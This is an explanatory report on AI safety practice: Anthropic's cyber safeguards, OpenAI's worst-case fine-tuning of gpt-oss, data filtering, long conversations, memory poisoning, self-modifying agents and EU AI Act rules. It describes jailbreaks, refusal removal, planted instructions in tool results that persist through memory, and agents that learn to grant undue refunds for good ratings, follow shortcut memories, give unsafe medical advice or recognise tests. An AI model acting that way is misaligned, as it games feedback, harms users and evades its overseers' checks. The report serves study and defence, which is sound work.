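On 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, a more capable model that lets anyone search for vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which programmers write software. Anthropic had previously tried to restrict this type of request. The new model still blocks searches in compiled binaries, the form that computers run. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model argues that defenders usually have the source code of their own software, while attackers more often have only the binary.

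The argument is weaker for open-source software, because attackers can read its code too. The Amazon report was about open-source code. Less than three months after the suspension, Anthropic was therefore openly allowing much of what the researchers had needed a jailbreak to get.

The best evidence for this change comes from a test in which models without the extra safeguards had to find and then exploit flaws in open-source programs. Mythos 5.1 has the same weights as Fable 5.1, and Claude Opus 5 is a less capable model that was already public.

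| | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of trials in which the model at least crashed the program | 79.4% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
| Programs in which the model took control of what ran next | 4 | 13 | 17 |

The three models were about equally good at finding flaws, but the Mythos models were much better at exploiting them. Letting Fable 5.1 find flaws while blocking exploits therefore gives attackers little that Opus 5 didn't already offer. The main weakness of this evidence is that testers already knew a way to crash each program, so the results may provide little evidence about subtle flaws that only the strongest model would notice. Anthropic had said in July that it wanted to keep blocking searches for those flaws.

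Tests of the new safeguards were also encouraging. An automated attacker built by the security firm Gray Swan got useful information from Fable 5.1 on two of 100 dual-use questions and none of 100 harmful ones. If the harmful questions were independent, no successes in 100 would still be compatible with a true success rate of about 3%.

Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and found no universal jailbreak. In four sessions, however, its testers produced an exploit by combining Fable 5.1's output with a weaker model's work. Anthropic's rules allow most of the individual requests they made to Fable 5.1. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results unaided, but doesn't report having tested this. If Anthropic is wrong, permitted requests that each look harmless could be harmful in combination.

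Fable 5.1 also blocks fewer harmless requests than Fable 5 did at launch. This improvement was much easier to measure than any loss of protection, because harmless requests are plentiful and users complain when one is blocked, while harmful requests are rare and the people who get one through don't report it. A developer who judges a looser classifier mainly by complaints will therefore tend to think it works well.

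Anthropic could run an old and a new classifier on its 30 days of stored traffic, then have staff review the requests that only the old one blocked. In the invented example, though, moving the limit from 0.2 to 0.5 would release 40,000 harmless requests and nine harmful ones, and a random sample of 1,000 of these would usually contain no harmful requests. So Anthropic would also need to test both classifiers on a large set of known harmful requests, including disguised ones. It tested Fable 5.1's classifiers on known harmful cyber requests and they caught essentially all of them, but a test that a classifier passes so easily can't show how close it is to failing.

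## Releasing the weights: OpenAI's gpt-oss

Anthropic could take Fable 5 offline within hours because it ran the model on its own servers. OpenAI gave up that option for gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models it released on 5 August 2025. The larger one, gpt-oss-120b, has about 117 billion weights and fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor. The smaller one runs on machines with 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI acknowledged in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that attackers could fine-tune the models to bypass refusals or do harm, and that it could not then add safeguards or revoke access.

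### What the developer gives up

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts gpt-oss with the sycophantic GPT-4o update, which OpenAI withdrew within days. When the paper was written, gpt-oss-120b had more than three million monthly downloads from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Nobody can withdraw those copies or monitor how people use them.

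The safety judgement therefore has to cover every version that anyone will make, for as long as copies exist. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that someone finds a way to make a model dangerous. The total chance is about 10% if the developer hosts the model and retires it after two years, but about 40% over ten years if the weights are public. Better open models will probably have replaced this one by then, which limits the practical harm.

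Open release also rules out most safeguard arguments, because the trained refusals are the only safeguard that comes with the weights, and they are cheap to remove. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites researchers who undid the safety training of a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights using less than $200 of computing power.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original models on Hugging Face, published between January 2024 and March 2026, whose makers had deliberately removed refusals. The average rose from about 89 a month to 338 after someone released a tool that automated the work. Other users repackaged each model 2.4 times on average, usually compressing it to run on ordinary computers, so deleting the original does not remove the model. 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications that use or recommend such models and classified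 a quarter of them as explicitly malicious.

A model without refusals is dangerous only if it is capable enough to help with something harmful. A developer who wants to publish weights therefore needs to argue that the model would lack that capability even after hostile fine-tuning. OpenAI tried to make this argument for gpt-oss by building the most dangerous versions it could and testing them.

### Making gpt-oss as dangerous as possible

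Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They retrained the larger model with OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system, which was probably better than anything such an attacker would have.

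OpenAI removed gpt-oss's refusals by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and the model stayed about as capable as before.

For biology, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to research questions with a web browser and added expert data from public and internal sources. It also used its o3 model to insert mistakes into laboratory protocols, and trained gpt-oss to find them. In early experiments, gpt-oss had lagged furthest behind human experts at this task.

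For hacking, OpenAI trained a separate version of the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles that involve finding a hidden string, often by breaking into a program. The model could use security tools and browse the web, except for sites that held the solutions.

The table compares the fine-tuned models with human experts. The expert score for the first test comes from the study, and the other expert scores come from OpenAI's model card.

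| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long questions about creating biological threats | About 20% | Higher |
| Little-known practical laboratory knowledge | 63% for a strong individual, 80% for the experts' consensus | Between the two |
| Correcting errors in published protocols | 42% for the median expert | Lower |
| Correcting errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% for a strong individual | Lower |
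| Attacks on five small simulated networks | Not measured | No success without hints |

The released version scored zero on the long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. With refusals removed and the extra training, the model scored higher than the experts. A developer who tested only the released version could have wrongly concluded that the model was incapable of answering the questions.

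OpenAI also compared fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had rated below "High", the level under "Critical" in its rules. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on practical laboratory knowledge and did worse on OpenAI's other biology tests. On four tests from SecureBio, they did about equally well on average. In professional-level hacking challenges, fine-tuned gpt-oss scored three points below o3, and the training had hardly improved its performance.

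### Why OpenAI released it

On absolute risk, OpenAI argued that even the worst version of gpt-oss did not reach High. It also argued that the release added little risk beyond what would exist without it. This added risk is often called marginal risk. On most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss, so an attacker would gain little from the release.

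The case that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk became stronger while OpenAI was still testing it. OpenAI had mainly been comparing it with the Chinese model DeepSeek R1-0528, which SecureBio found generally weaker than fine-tuned gpt-oss. Then two more Chinese models came out, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and OpenAI concluded that they were competitive with gpt-oss. If OpenAI had released the same model a few weeks earlier, it would have added more risk.

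The comparison makes OpenAI's conclusion more cautious because it sets the most dangerous version of gpt-oss against other open models that Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune. An attacker could have made those models more dangerous too.

The argument about absolute risk depends on how far o3 was from High, and o3 may have been close. METR (2025), one of the outside reviewers, points out that o3 had beaten the expert baselines on every biology test but one of the four, ProtocolQA, which covers published protocols. The case that o3 was below High therefore depended heavily on that test's accuracy. OpenAI had also treated ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, as High in biology.

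### The outside review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. It added training data on protocol errors and wrote a new test based on protocols not available online that experts had used themselves. It also fixed ProtocolQA, which had overstated the models' performance, and re-ran it.

METR's review was narrow. OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days, and it did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account for approval. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to an earlier draft of the study, though METR says its conclusions did not change.

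METR also asked for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but did not share them. Outsiders can therefore check that gpt-oss did no better than o3 on most tests, but they can't tell how far either model was from those thresholds.

The review also left out attackers who build on someone else's work. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively for its own research and publishes the result. An attacker who downloaded that model would only have to remove its refusals, which would take a small fraction of the budget OpenAI assumed.

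### What better methods could change

OpenAI measured what one strong team could get gpt-oss to do in the summer of 2025, but an attacker can use the best method published since. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited, their scaffolds were simple, and they did not try training the model on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data.

The hacking result is probably the less durable of the two. Most of the failures came from misjudging time limits, struggling with tools and giving up too early on promising approaches, and had little to do with security knowledge. Better scaffolds can help with such problems, as when OpenAI nearly tripled another model's score on a puzzle test by changing two settings. Wallace and colleagues tried some scaffolding and other methods on the hacking tests, but none added more than four percentage points.

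They also estimated how far repeated attempts would help, using the formula

$$\text{chance of at least one success in } k \text{ attempts} = 1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}$$

where $p$ is the success rate of one attempt and $\alpha$ describes how much the attempts differ. If $\alpha = 1$, the attempts are independent. If it is lower, the model tends to repeat its mistakes, so each retry adds less. For example, with a 10% success rate per attempt, a 75% chance of success takes about 13 attempts if $\alpha = 1$ and about 173 if $\alpha = 0.5$. For the professional challenges, Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75%. That might deter someone who is attacking a live network and wants to stay hidden, but not someone who is searching a copy of a program for flaws.

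The biology results may depend more on data than on scaffolds. Having several copies of the model answer each question and taking the most common answer did not improve scores on the test of practical laboratory knowledge. Good data on laboratory work is scarce, but a company with its own experimental records might have much more than OpenAI had.

The best check would be to repeat the 2025 tests on the strongest current derivatives of gpt-oss, with current scaffolds. Nobody seems to have published such a test. Counts of downloads and derivatives measure how far open models have spread, but not how dangerous any copy is.

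### Added risk as a standard

The risk that gpt-oss adds to what other models already pose can fall even as gpt-oss becomes more dangerous. Suppose its best version scores 40 on a test of dangerous ability at release, and the best rival scores 38. Two years later, better scaffolds have raised gpt-oss to 55, but a new open model scores 70. An attacker can do more with gpt-oss than at release, but would lose nothing if every copy disappeared, because they could use the stronger model instead.

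The newer open-weight model Kimi K3 is probably better at hacking than gpt-oss. No model in OpenAI's 2025 tests could break into any of the five small networks unaided. Kimi K3 has since completed AISI's 32-step corporate attack, though only once. The networks differ, so the results are not directly comparable, but gpt-oss is unlikely to be an attacker's first choice today.

A standard based only on added risk also puts no limit on absolute risk. If a score of 60 marks serious danger and the best open model scores 40, five developers could each release a model four points better than the last. The fifth model would reach 60, though no developer had added more than four points. Wallace and colleagues warn about such a sequence and recommend that developers consider absolute risk as well. OpenAI considered both added and absolute risk for gpt-oss, but a limit on absolute risk constrains a developer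 only if it is fixed in advance, and it must be public for outsiders to check it.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

Since anyone can remove refusals, some researchers try to keep a model from learning dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on data without documents about topics related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of technical terms, about 8% of the main training data. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on tests of unrelated abilities.

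The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant text, while earlier protective methods had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not restore the knowledge either. This is an advantage over refusals, which a company can weaken by accident when it trains a model for customer service.

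But a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well on questions about biological threats. A second method, which scrambles the model's internal signals on such topics, prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and supplied passages. The study also relied on multiple-choice questions about harmless related facts, and its models were weaker than other open models of their size.

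The cost of undoing the filter depends on whether the attacker already has suitable text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing power would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues think good data would be the main obstacle and might cost tens of thousands of dollars. Someone would have to pay for the data only once, though, because a dataset can be shared as easily as a model.

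Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on models that learn from protein sequences rather than text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting them, and the effect grew with model size. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for $47 to $79 of computing time, even in the largest model, which had 3 billion weights. Recovery cost more in larger models, so filtering might protect very large ones better. The tests measured how well the models predict protein properties, and creating a dangerous virus would take many other skills.

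Rosati, Carbo and colleagues challenge the main result of *Deep Ignorance* in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026). They found that much of the filtered model's apparent resistance to tampering came from how its weights happened to be arranged. Rearranging the weights without changing the model's answers removed most of the advantage in short training runs.

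OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss too, with little visible effect. It reused a filter from GPT-4o and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way, and found no clear difference in biology. A model can probably still learn a fact that appears in many documents after half of them are removed. Casper and colleagues conclude that the details of a filter may matter a lot, but developers rarely publish enough of them to compare filters properly.

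A newer approach trains the model against the unwanted knowledge while it is still learning everything else. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tested this using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In a model with 1 billion weights, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text to restore the knowledge as with filtering alone. If the same factor applied to the *Deep Ignorance* models, a $50 training run would cost $1,000. That would stop some casual users, but not the attacker OpenAI had in mind.

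### The case for openness

Open weights have benefits that a hosted model can't fully match. A hospital can run gpt-oss on its own machines, so patient records stay on site. OpenAI reports that the larger model nearly matched o3 on HealthBench, so it could be useful where privacy rules or cost prevent the use of a hosted service. The hospital can also check that the file it runs today is the one it tested, which customers of the 13 providers in the ICML audit could not do. The release can't be undone, which protects users as well as attackers, because the hospital can't have its copy withdrawn overnight the way Fable 5's users lost access.

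Another benefit of open weights is that outsiders can study them. Much of what is known about how fine-tuning weakens refusals comes from experiments on open Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Defenders can also adapt open models. For example, OpenAI has published gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that judges whether content breaks a written policy, so other companies can build filters from it.

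The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor the risks and act if they grew. Toh and Jain would keep weights open for less capable models but not for the most capable ones, where a single unsafe derivative could do much more damage.

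The small added risk supports the release of gpt-oss, but the added benefit is also smaller when gpt-oss is compared with models that were already available. If Kimi K2 could already give an attacker nearly the same help, it could also give a hospital or a researcher much of the same help. The release still gave users another supplier and a model small enough to run on one processor. Those gains may well have outweighed the added risk in August 2025, but OpenAI's study measured only the risk.

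## Long conversations, memory and learning during use

A model's behaviour can also change through ordinary use, even if nobody retrains it. Each answer depends on the whole conversation so far. Many products carry notes from one conversation into the next, and some agents revise their own tools, procedures or weights as they work.

### When a conversation runs long

OpenAI acknowledged in its statement *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges. In long ones, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages it might give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. The model's weights don't change during the conversation, so presumably the safety training has less influence on each answer as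 the conversation fills with other text.

OpenAI made the statement after what it called heartbreaking cases of people using ChatGPT during acute crises. OpenAI says a California court has since combined several mental-health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding.

A week later, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI announced parental controls and said it would send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. On 3 October, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model with help from more than 170 mental health experts. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that, in a test with more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the new version behaved as OpenAI wanted 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the old one. OpenAI also put together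 a set of long conversations that were likely to go wrong, and estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in them.

OpenAI did not define "reliable". If 95% of single answers were acceptable and failures were independent, a conversation with 20 answers would contain at least one bad answer about 64% of the time. If 95% of whole conversations were free of bad answers, only 5% would contain one. OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty, so ordinary ones should go better, but even rare failures matter at ChatGPT's size. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With the 500 million weekly users ChatGPT had in April 2025, that would be 750,000 people a week.

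Some warning signs add up only over time. OpenAI later introduced safety summaries, notes that carry such context forward. In its tests of GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others.

### Weakening or just more chances to fail

A failure late in a long conversation does not prove that a safeguard has weakened, because every turn is another chance to fail. Suppose a safeguard holds in 99.9% of turns and never weakens. The chance of at least one failure in 1,000 independent turns is still

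$$1-0.999^{1000}\approx 63\%.$$

The table compares it with an invented safeguard that starts out better and then weakens.

| | Constant safeguard | Weakening safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failure rate in turns 1 to 500 | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| Failure rate in turns 501 to 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.18% |
| At least one failure in a 1,000-turn conversation | 63% | 63% |
| At least one failure in ten 100-turn conversations | 63% | 18% |

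Counting only the conversations with a failure does not distinguish a safeguard that weakens as a conversation goes on from one that fails at a constant rate. The difference matters because starting a new chat every 100 turns helps a lot with the weakening safeguard but not at all with the constant one. To find out which kind they have, testers need to measure the failure rate at each point in the conversation.

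*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) tested three open-weight models this way. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing one harmful request, either for specialised medical advice or for information on building weapons. The table shows the share of safe answers at three points.

| Model and request | First answer | 6th answer | 51st answer |
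| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-20b, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| gpt-oss-20b, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Each figure is the share of safe answers at one point in the conversation, so the decline can't be explained by longer conversations giving a model more chances to fail. Salmani and Lewis don't claim that length alone caused it. The simulated user kept trying throughout, and any unsafe answer stayed in the conversation and may have encouraged the next one. The user's messages generally became milder while the answers got worse, which also suggests that earlier turns affected the answers. The study covers only two requests, and a single classifier, a version of Llama Guard, judged every answer.

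The content of a user's follow-up can matter as much as the length of the conversation. *TAF-MED* (2026) describes 4,000 three-turn conversations in which users said they planned to treat themselves. The share of unsafe answers rose from 26.4% in the first turn to 63.0% in the second, then fell to 53.1% in the third, and 71.6% of conversations contained at least one unsafe answer. When the first answer was safe, follow-ups about what other people do led to unsafe guidance 79.9% of the time, compared with 21.5% for follow-ups about getting hold of a medicine.

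Long conversations can also make a model too cautious. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) found that models' answers in simulated conversations with children often got worse over several turns, mainly because the models gave more generic refusals and less emotional support. Harmful content did not generally increase.

A firm refusal at the start of a conversation is a poor predictor of how safe the rest will be. In *Useless but Safe?* (2026), conversations that began with a firm refusal ended up about as harmful as those that began with a helpful answer. The safety of the first answer still had some predictive value after the researchers accounted for what the user did later. But measuring how often a model refuses single requests can't replace testing it on whole conversations.

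### Memory that outlasts the conversation

A new chat normally clears the model's context, but a memory system restores some of it by storing notes and retrieving those that seem relevant. An error or a planted instruction can therefore carry over into later conversations.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely claims the user wants invoices forwarded to an outside address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but one that stores the claim as a preference could leak every later invoice, long after the email has left its context.

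Researchers tested attacks on AI agents' memory using 155 sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. In each sequence, they added one malicious instruction to a single tool result, then had the agent continue with ordinary tasks. Every task began with a fresh context plus whatever the memory system retrieved, so the instruction could affect later tasks only through memory. All five memory systems were vulnerable, but to very different degrees. When a second model rewrote the instruction to suit each memory system, attack success rose by about 2% to 31%.

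Yang and colleagues measure both the share of sequences in which the instruction ever worked and the share of later tasks it affected. If there are ten sequences with ten later tasks each, and the instruction affects one task in each of five sequences, the first figure is 50% and the second is 5%. The first figure matters more if a single success can empty a bank account.

A planted instruction can also spread within the memory. If the agent retrieves it, acts on it and stores a record of what it did, that record may contain a second copy of the instruction. Deleting the original note would leave that copy in place.

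In these tests the agent always received the malicious text, so they don't show how often real attackers would manage to deliver it. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that outside content also caused the commercial assistants ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to store invented facts about the user, which could influence their later behaviour. Giving the model extra instructions as a defence worked inconsistently. Detectors that read a model's internal signals did much better, with a ROC-AUC of 93% to 99%. This fell to 74% to 85% when the researchers transferred a detector to another model, so a developer might have to retrain it after an update.

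*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that storing and retrieving notes more freely makes agents better at long tasks but easier to poison. Existing defences against prompt injection covered only some memory-poisoning attacks.

Even true memories can cause harm. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey by Chen, Feng and colleagues, describes research in which accurate personal details made a harmful request look legitimate. Checking that every memory is true would not prevent this.

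### Agents that change themselves

Some agents use their memory to improve at their work, and may also write new tools, reorganise their procedures or retrain their weights. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call such self-improvement "misevolution" when it has unintended harmful results.

In one experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through three rounds of software tasks and wrote down strategies from its experience. In another, an automated method reorganised a different agent's steps to improve its programming. The table shows how often each agent refused requests for harmful code.

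| What changed | Before | After | After, with a cautionary instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Procedure | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The weights did not change in either experiment. The agent with memory produced harmful code for 20.6% of the requests, up from 0.6%, so many of the requests it no longer refused did not result in harmful code. The reorganised agent wrote three solutions and combined them, sometimes favouring the most detailed and most harmful one.

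A single event can change an agent's behaviour. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent every ten rounds. Its safety stayed stable for the first 50 rounds. Some time after that, it granted an unreasonable refund and got a high rating. It then treated refunds as a way to earn good ratings, and by round 60 its safety had collapsed. The experiment does not show how often this would happen in a real business.

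Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 sets of memories in which a shortcut had earned good feedback, then gave the agent a new case. One medical agent reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. On average, the models responded unsafely in 71.8% of cases with these memories and in none without them. The researchers designed the memories to mislead, so the figure measures how easily the models follow bad lessons, not how often agents would learn such lessons by themselves.

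Agents also handled tools unsafely. In 25 pairs of tasks, they could write a tool for a harmless job and then reuse it in a riskier one. The second task ended unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. Shao and colleagues offered agents 371 software projects with hidden malicious code, and the best of six models refused only 7.3% of them.

When models retrained their own weights, they gradually became less safe, even though the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. An extra round of safety training raised one model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

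In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the memory and tool tests on 11 newer models. The effect of misleading memories varied by model. With them, GPT-5.2's share of unsafe responses rose from 0% to 100% in customer service and from 0% to 50% in medicine, but stayed at 0% in finance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe response in any of the 40 cases, though its true rate could be as high as about 7% (at 95% confidence).

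In the software test, Claude accepted 86% of the malicious projects. A reminder that outside code may be unsafe cut this to 3%, but the same reminder lowered Kimi K2's rate only from 88% to 87%. A developer who switches the model inside an agent can't assume that an old fix will still work.

Agents can also become safer by rewriting their own instructions. Liu and colleagues let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where they could rewrite the file that held their core instructions. The researchers then gave one agent's rewritten file to four models and tried 30 prompt injection attacks on each. The success rate fell for every model, from 53% to 33% for Qwen3-32B but by only one attack for two of the others. About a quarter of randomly sampled posts on the site dealt with safety or attacks, which may explain the improvement. A forum full of tips for getting around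 restrictions might have had the opposite effect.

Researchers have studied some kinds of change much more than others. Chen and colleagues sorted 577 papers by what carries the change from one task to the next.

| What carries the change | Papers | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Workflows, including coordination between agents | 224 | 39% |
| Memory | 201 | 35% |
| Tools and skills | 108 | 19% |
| The model itself | 44 | 8% |

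The counts are rough because Chen and colleagues had low confidence in most of their classifications. They found little evidence on whether a repaired agent stays safe once it starts learning again.

### A model that keeps learning after its test

If a model's weights change while people use it, testers no longer have a fixed model to test. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative makes this argument in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), using an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Today a developer would train CodeBot, freeze its weights, test it and release it. Customers would use the same model that was tested, so the results would apply to it until the next version came out.

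Suppose CodeBot updates its weights whenever a programmer accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. After six months its weights differ from those the developer tested, and there has been no new release to prompt another test. It may have learned how to exploit software flaws from security researchers who discussed them for good reasons. It may also have learned to recognise tests and behave more cautiously in them.

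CodeBot could also learn to give in when users object to a refusal. Suppose 98 of every 100 people who object have a legitimate purpose and the other two are attackers. A system that learns from user satisfaction will learn to give in because doing so pleases the 98, even though it also helps the attackers.

CodeBot is hypothetical, but there is evidence for parts of the argument. Fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusals in most of the models that Seth and colleagues tested, and a reward for users' approval contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy. The Oxford essay also explains that changes to a model's weights are harder to undo than changes to its memory, because a developer can delete a harmful note but nobody knows how to reliably remove one harmful lesson from the weights.

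Few deployed systems learn this way so far. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) reports that Cursor updates Tab, its code-suggestion model, several times a day. At the time, no AI lab had released a general-purpose model that updated itself through everyday use. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues still described the weights of deployed language models as typically fixed. For now, users are much more likely to encounter stored memory. According to the Oxford essay, continual learning in the most advanced models will probably take a while to arrive.

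Cursor's practice already makes testing harder, even if each update counts as a separate version. A developer who released four versions a day would have six hours to test each one before releasing the next.

### Ways to keep the changes in check

Resetting is the simplest remedy for a long conversation or a bad stored memory, because the weights have not changed. But a full reset deletes the context that made the assistant more useful to that person, and can delete information that keeps them safe. If a user mentioned suicide yesterday, the assistant should still take that into account today, which is the purpose of OpenAI's safety summaries.

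To remove only the harmful part of an agent's memory, a developer needs a log of where each note came from and what the agent later derived from it. Chen and colleagues describe an attack in which a harmful skill kept working after the records it was derived from were gone. If the problem is in the model's weights, a developer can restore a copy saved before the problem began, but loses everything the model has learned since. Neither remedy undoes actions the agent has already taken, such as sending an invoice.

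Regular tests can catch changes that nobody noticed in the log. How often to run them depends on how suddenly the system can change. If an agent serves 1,000 customers a day and its developer tests it every Monday, a change like the one in the refund experiment could affect up to 7,000 customers before the next test. The Oxford essay warns that a model that learns during use may also learn from the tests. The developer can avoid this by testing a copy and then deleting that copy, though it may already have learned from ordinary use what a test looks like.

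The essay also suggests checking after each update whether the internal mechanisms behind refusal are still intact. This could reveal damage before the model's answers change, but the methods are immature. For example, the score that Springer and colleagues calculated from a model's weights did not track the harm from LoRA training.

A developer can also limit what the system may learn. The essay proposes setting a maximum distance from the tested model, retesting whenever the model exceeds it, and separating the parts that learn from the parts that hold the safety training. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues set an interval for each weight, which is an early version of such a limit, but they have not shown that it can preserve a chatbot's refusals.

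Limits on memory are easier to enforce. If only the user's own messages could create a standing preference, the false email about invoices would not have created one. But the user would have to state preferences that the assistant could otherwise have learned from their mail. Ordinary software can also limit the damage from a bad lesson. If the payment system sends every refund above $50 to a member of staff, an agent that has learned to grant refunds too freely can't give away much at once. A payment limit would not have helped the user who had been shot, because the agent harmed them through its advice.

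## Rules on when a changed model must be judged again

An agent that rewrites its own memory can change with every task, and nobody can repeat a full safety assessment that often. Regulators and developers therefore need rules for which changes require a new judgement. These rules must catch the changes that make an earlier judgement outdated, without making developers spend their time re-testing harmless ones.

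The European Union's AI Act treats AI systems and the models inside them separately, with a different test for each.

### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act has special requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or form part of a medical device. Before release, such a system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against these requirements for a stated purpose. *The regulation of fine-tuning*, by Hacker and Holweg, explains that a later change counts as a "substantial modification" if the original assessment did not cover it and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. A customer who makes such a change can become the system's provider, the company legally responsible for it.

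*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer later uses it to judge its own staff for promotion, feeds it their performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a tool that analyses video recordings. If the original assessment did not anticipate these changes, they are probably a substantial modification.

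Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might use the system for all its vacancies, retrain it on the past year's applications, or lower the cut-off for the shortlist. The vendor might replace the underlying model with a newer version that is much more or much less accurate. Any of these changes could affect who gets a job. Whether a change counts as substantial depends largely on what the original assessment anticipated, so a vendor who defines that assessment broadly will have less to reassess later. In June 2026 the European Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on which changes count as substantial.

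These duties do not apply yet. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

Systems already in service by those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly. This gives companies a reason to avoid redesigning old systems. A company that redesigns a biased hiring system to make it fairer could bring it under the Act, while a competitor that keeps its biased system unchanged would not.

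### The one-third test for models

The rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied since 2 August 2025. Models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Before then, its AI Office relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, which it expected to continue, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

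The Act doesn't specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat the company as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which is the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

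A common estimate of the number of operations in a training run is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of tokens. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights on 10 million tokens therefore takes about $6 \times (70 \times 10^9) \times (10 \times 10^6) = 4.2 \times 10^{18}$ operations.

If the company can't find out or estimate how much computing power went into the original model, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ for any other general-purpose model.

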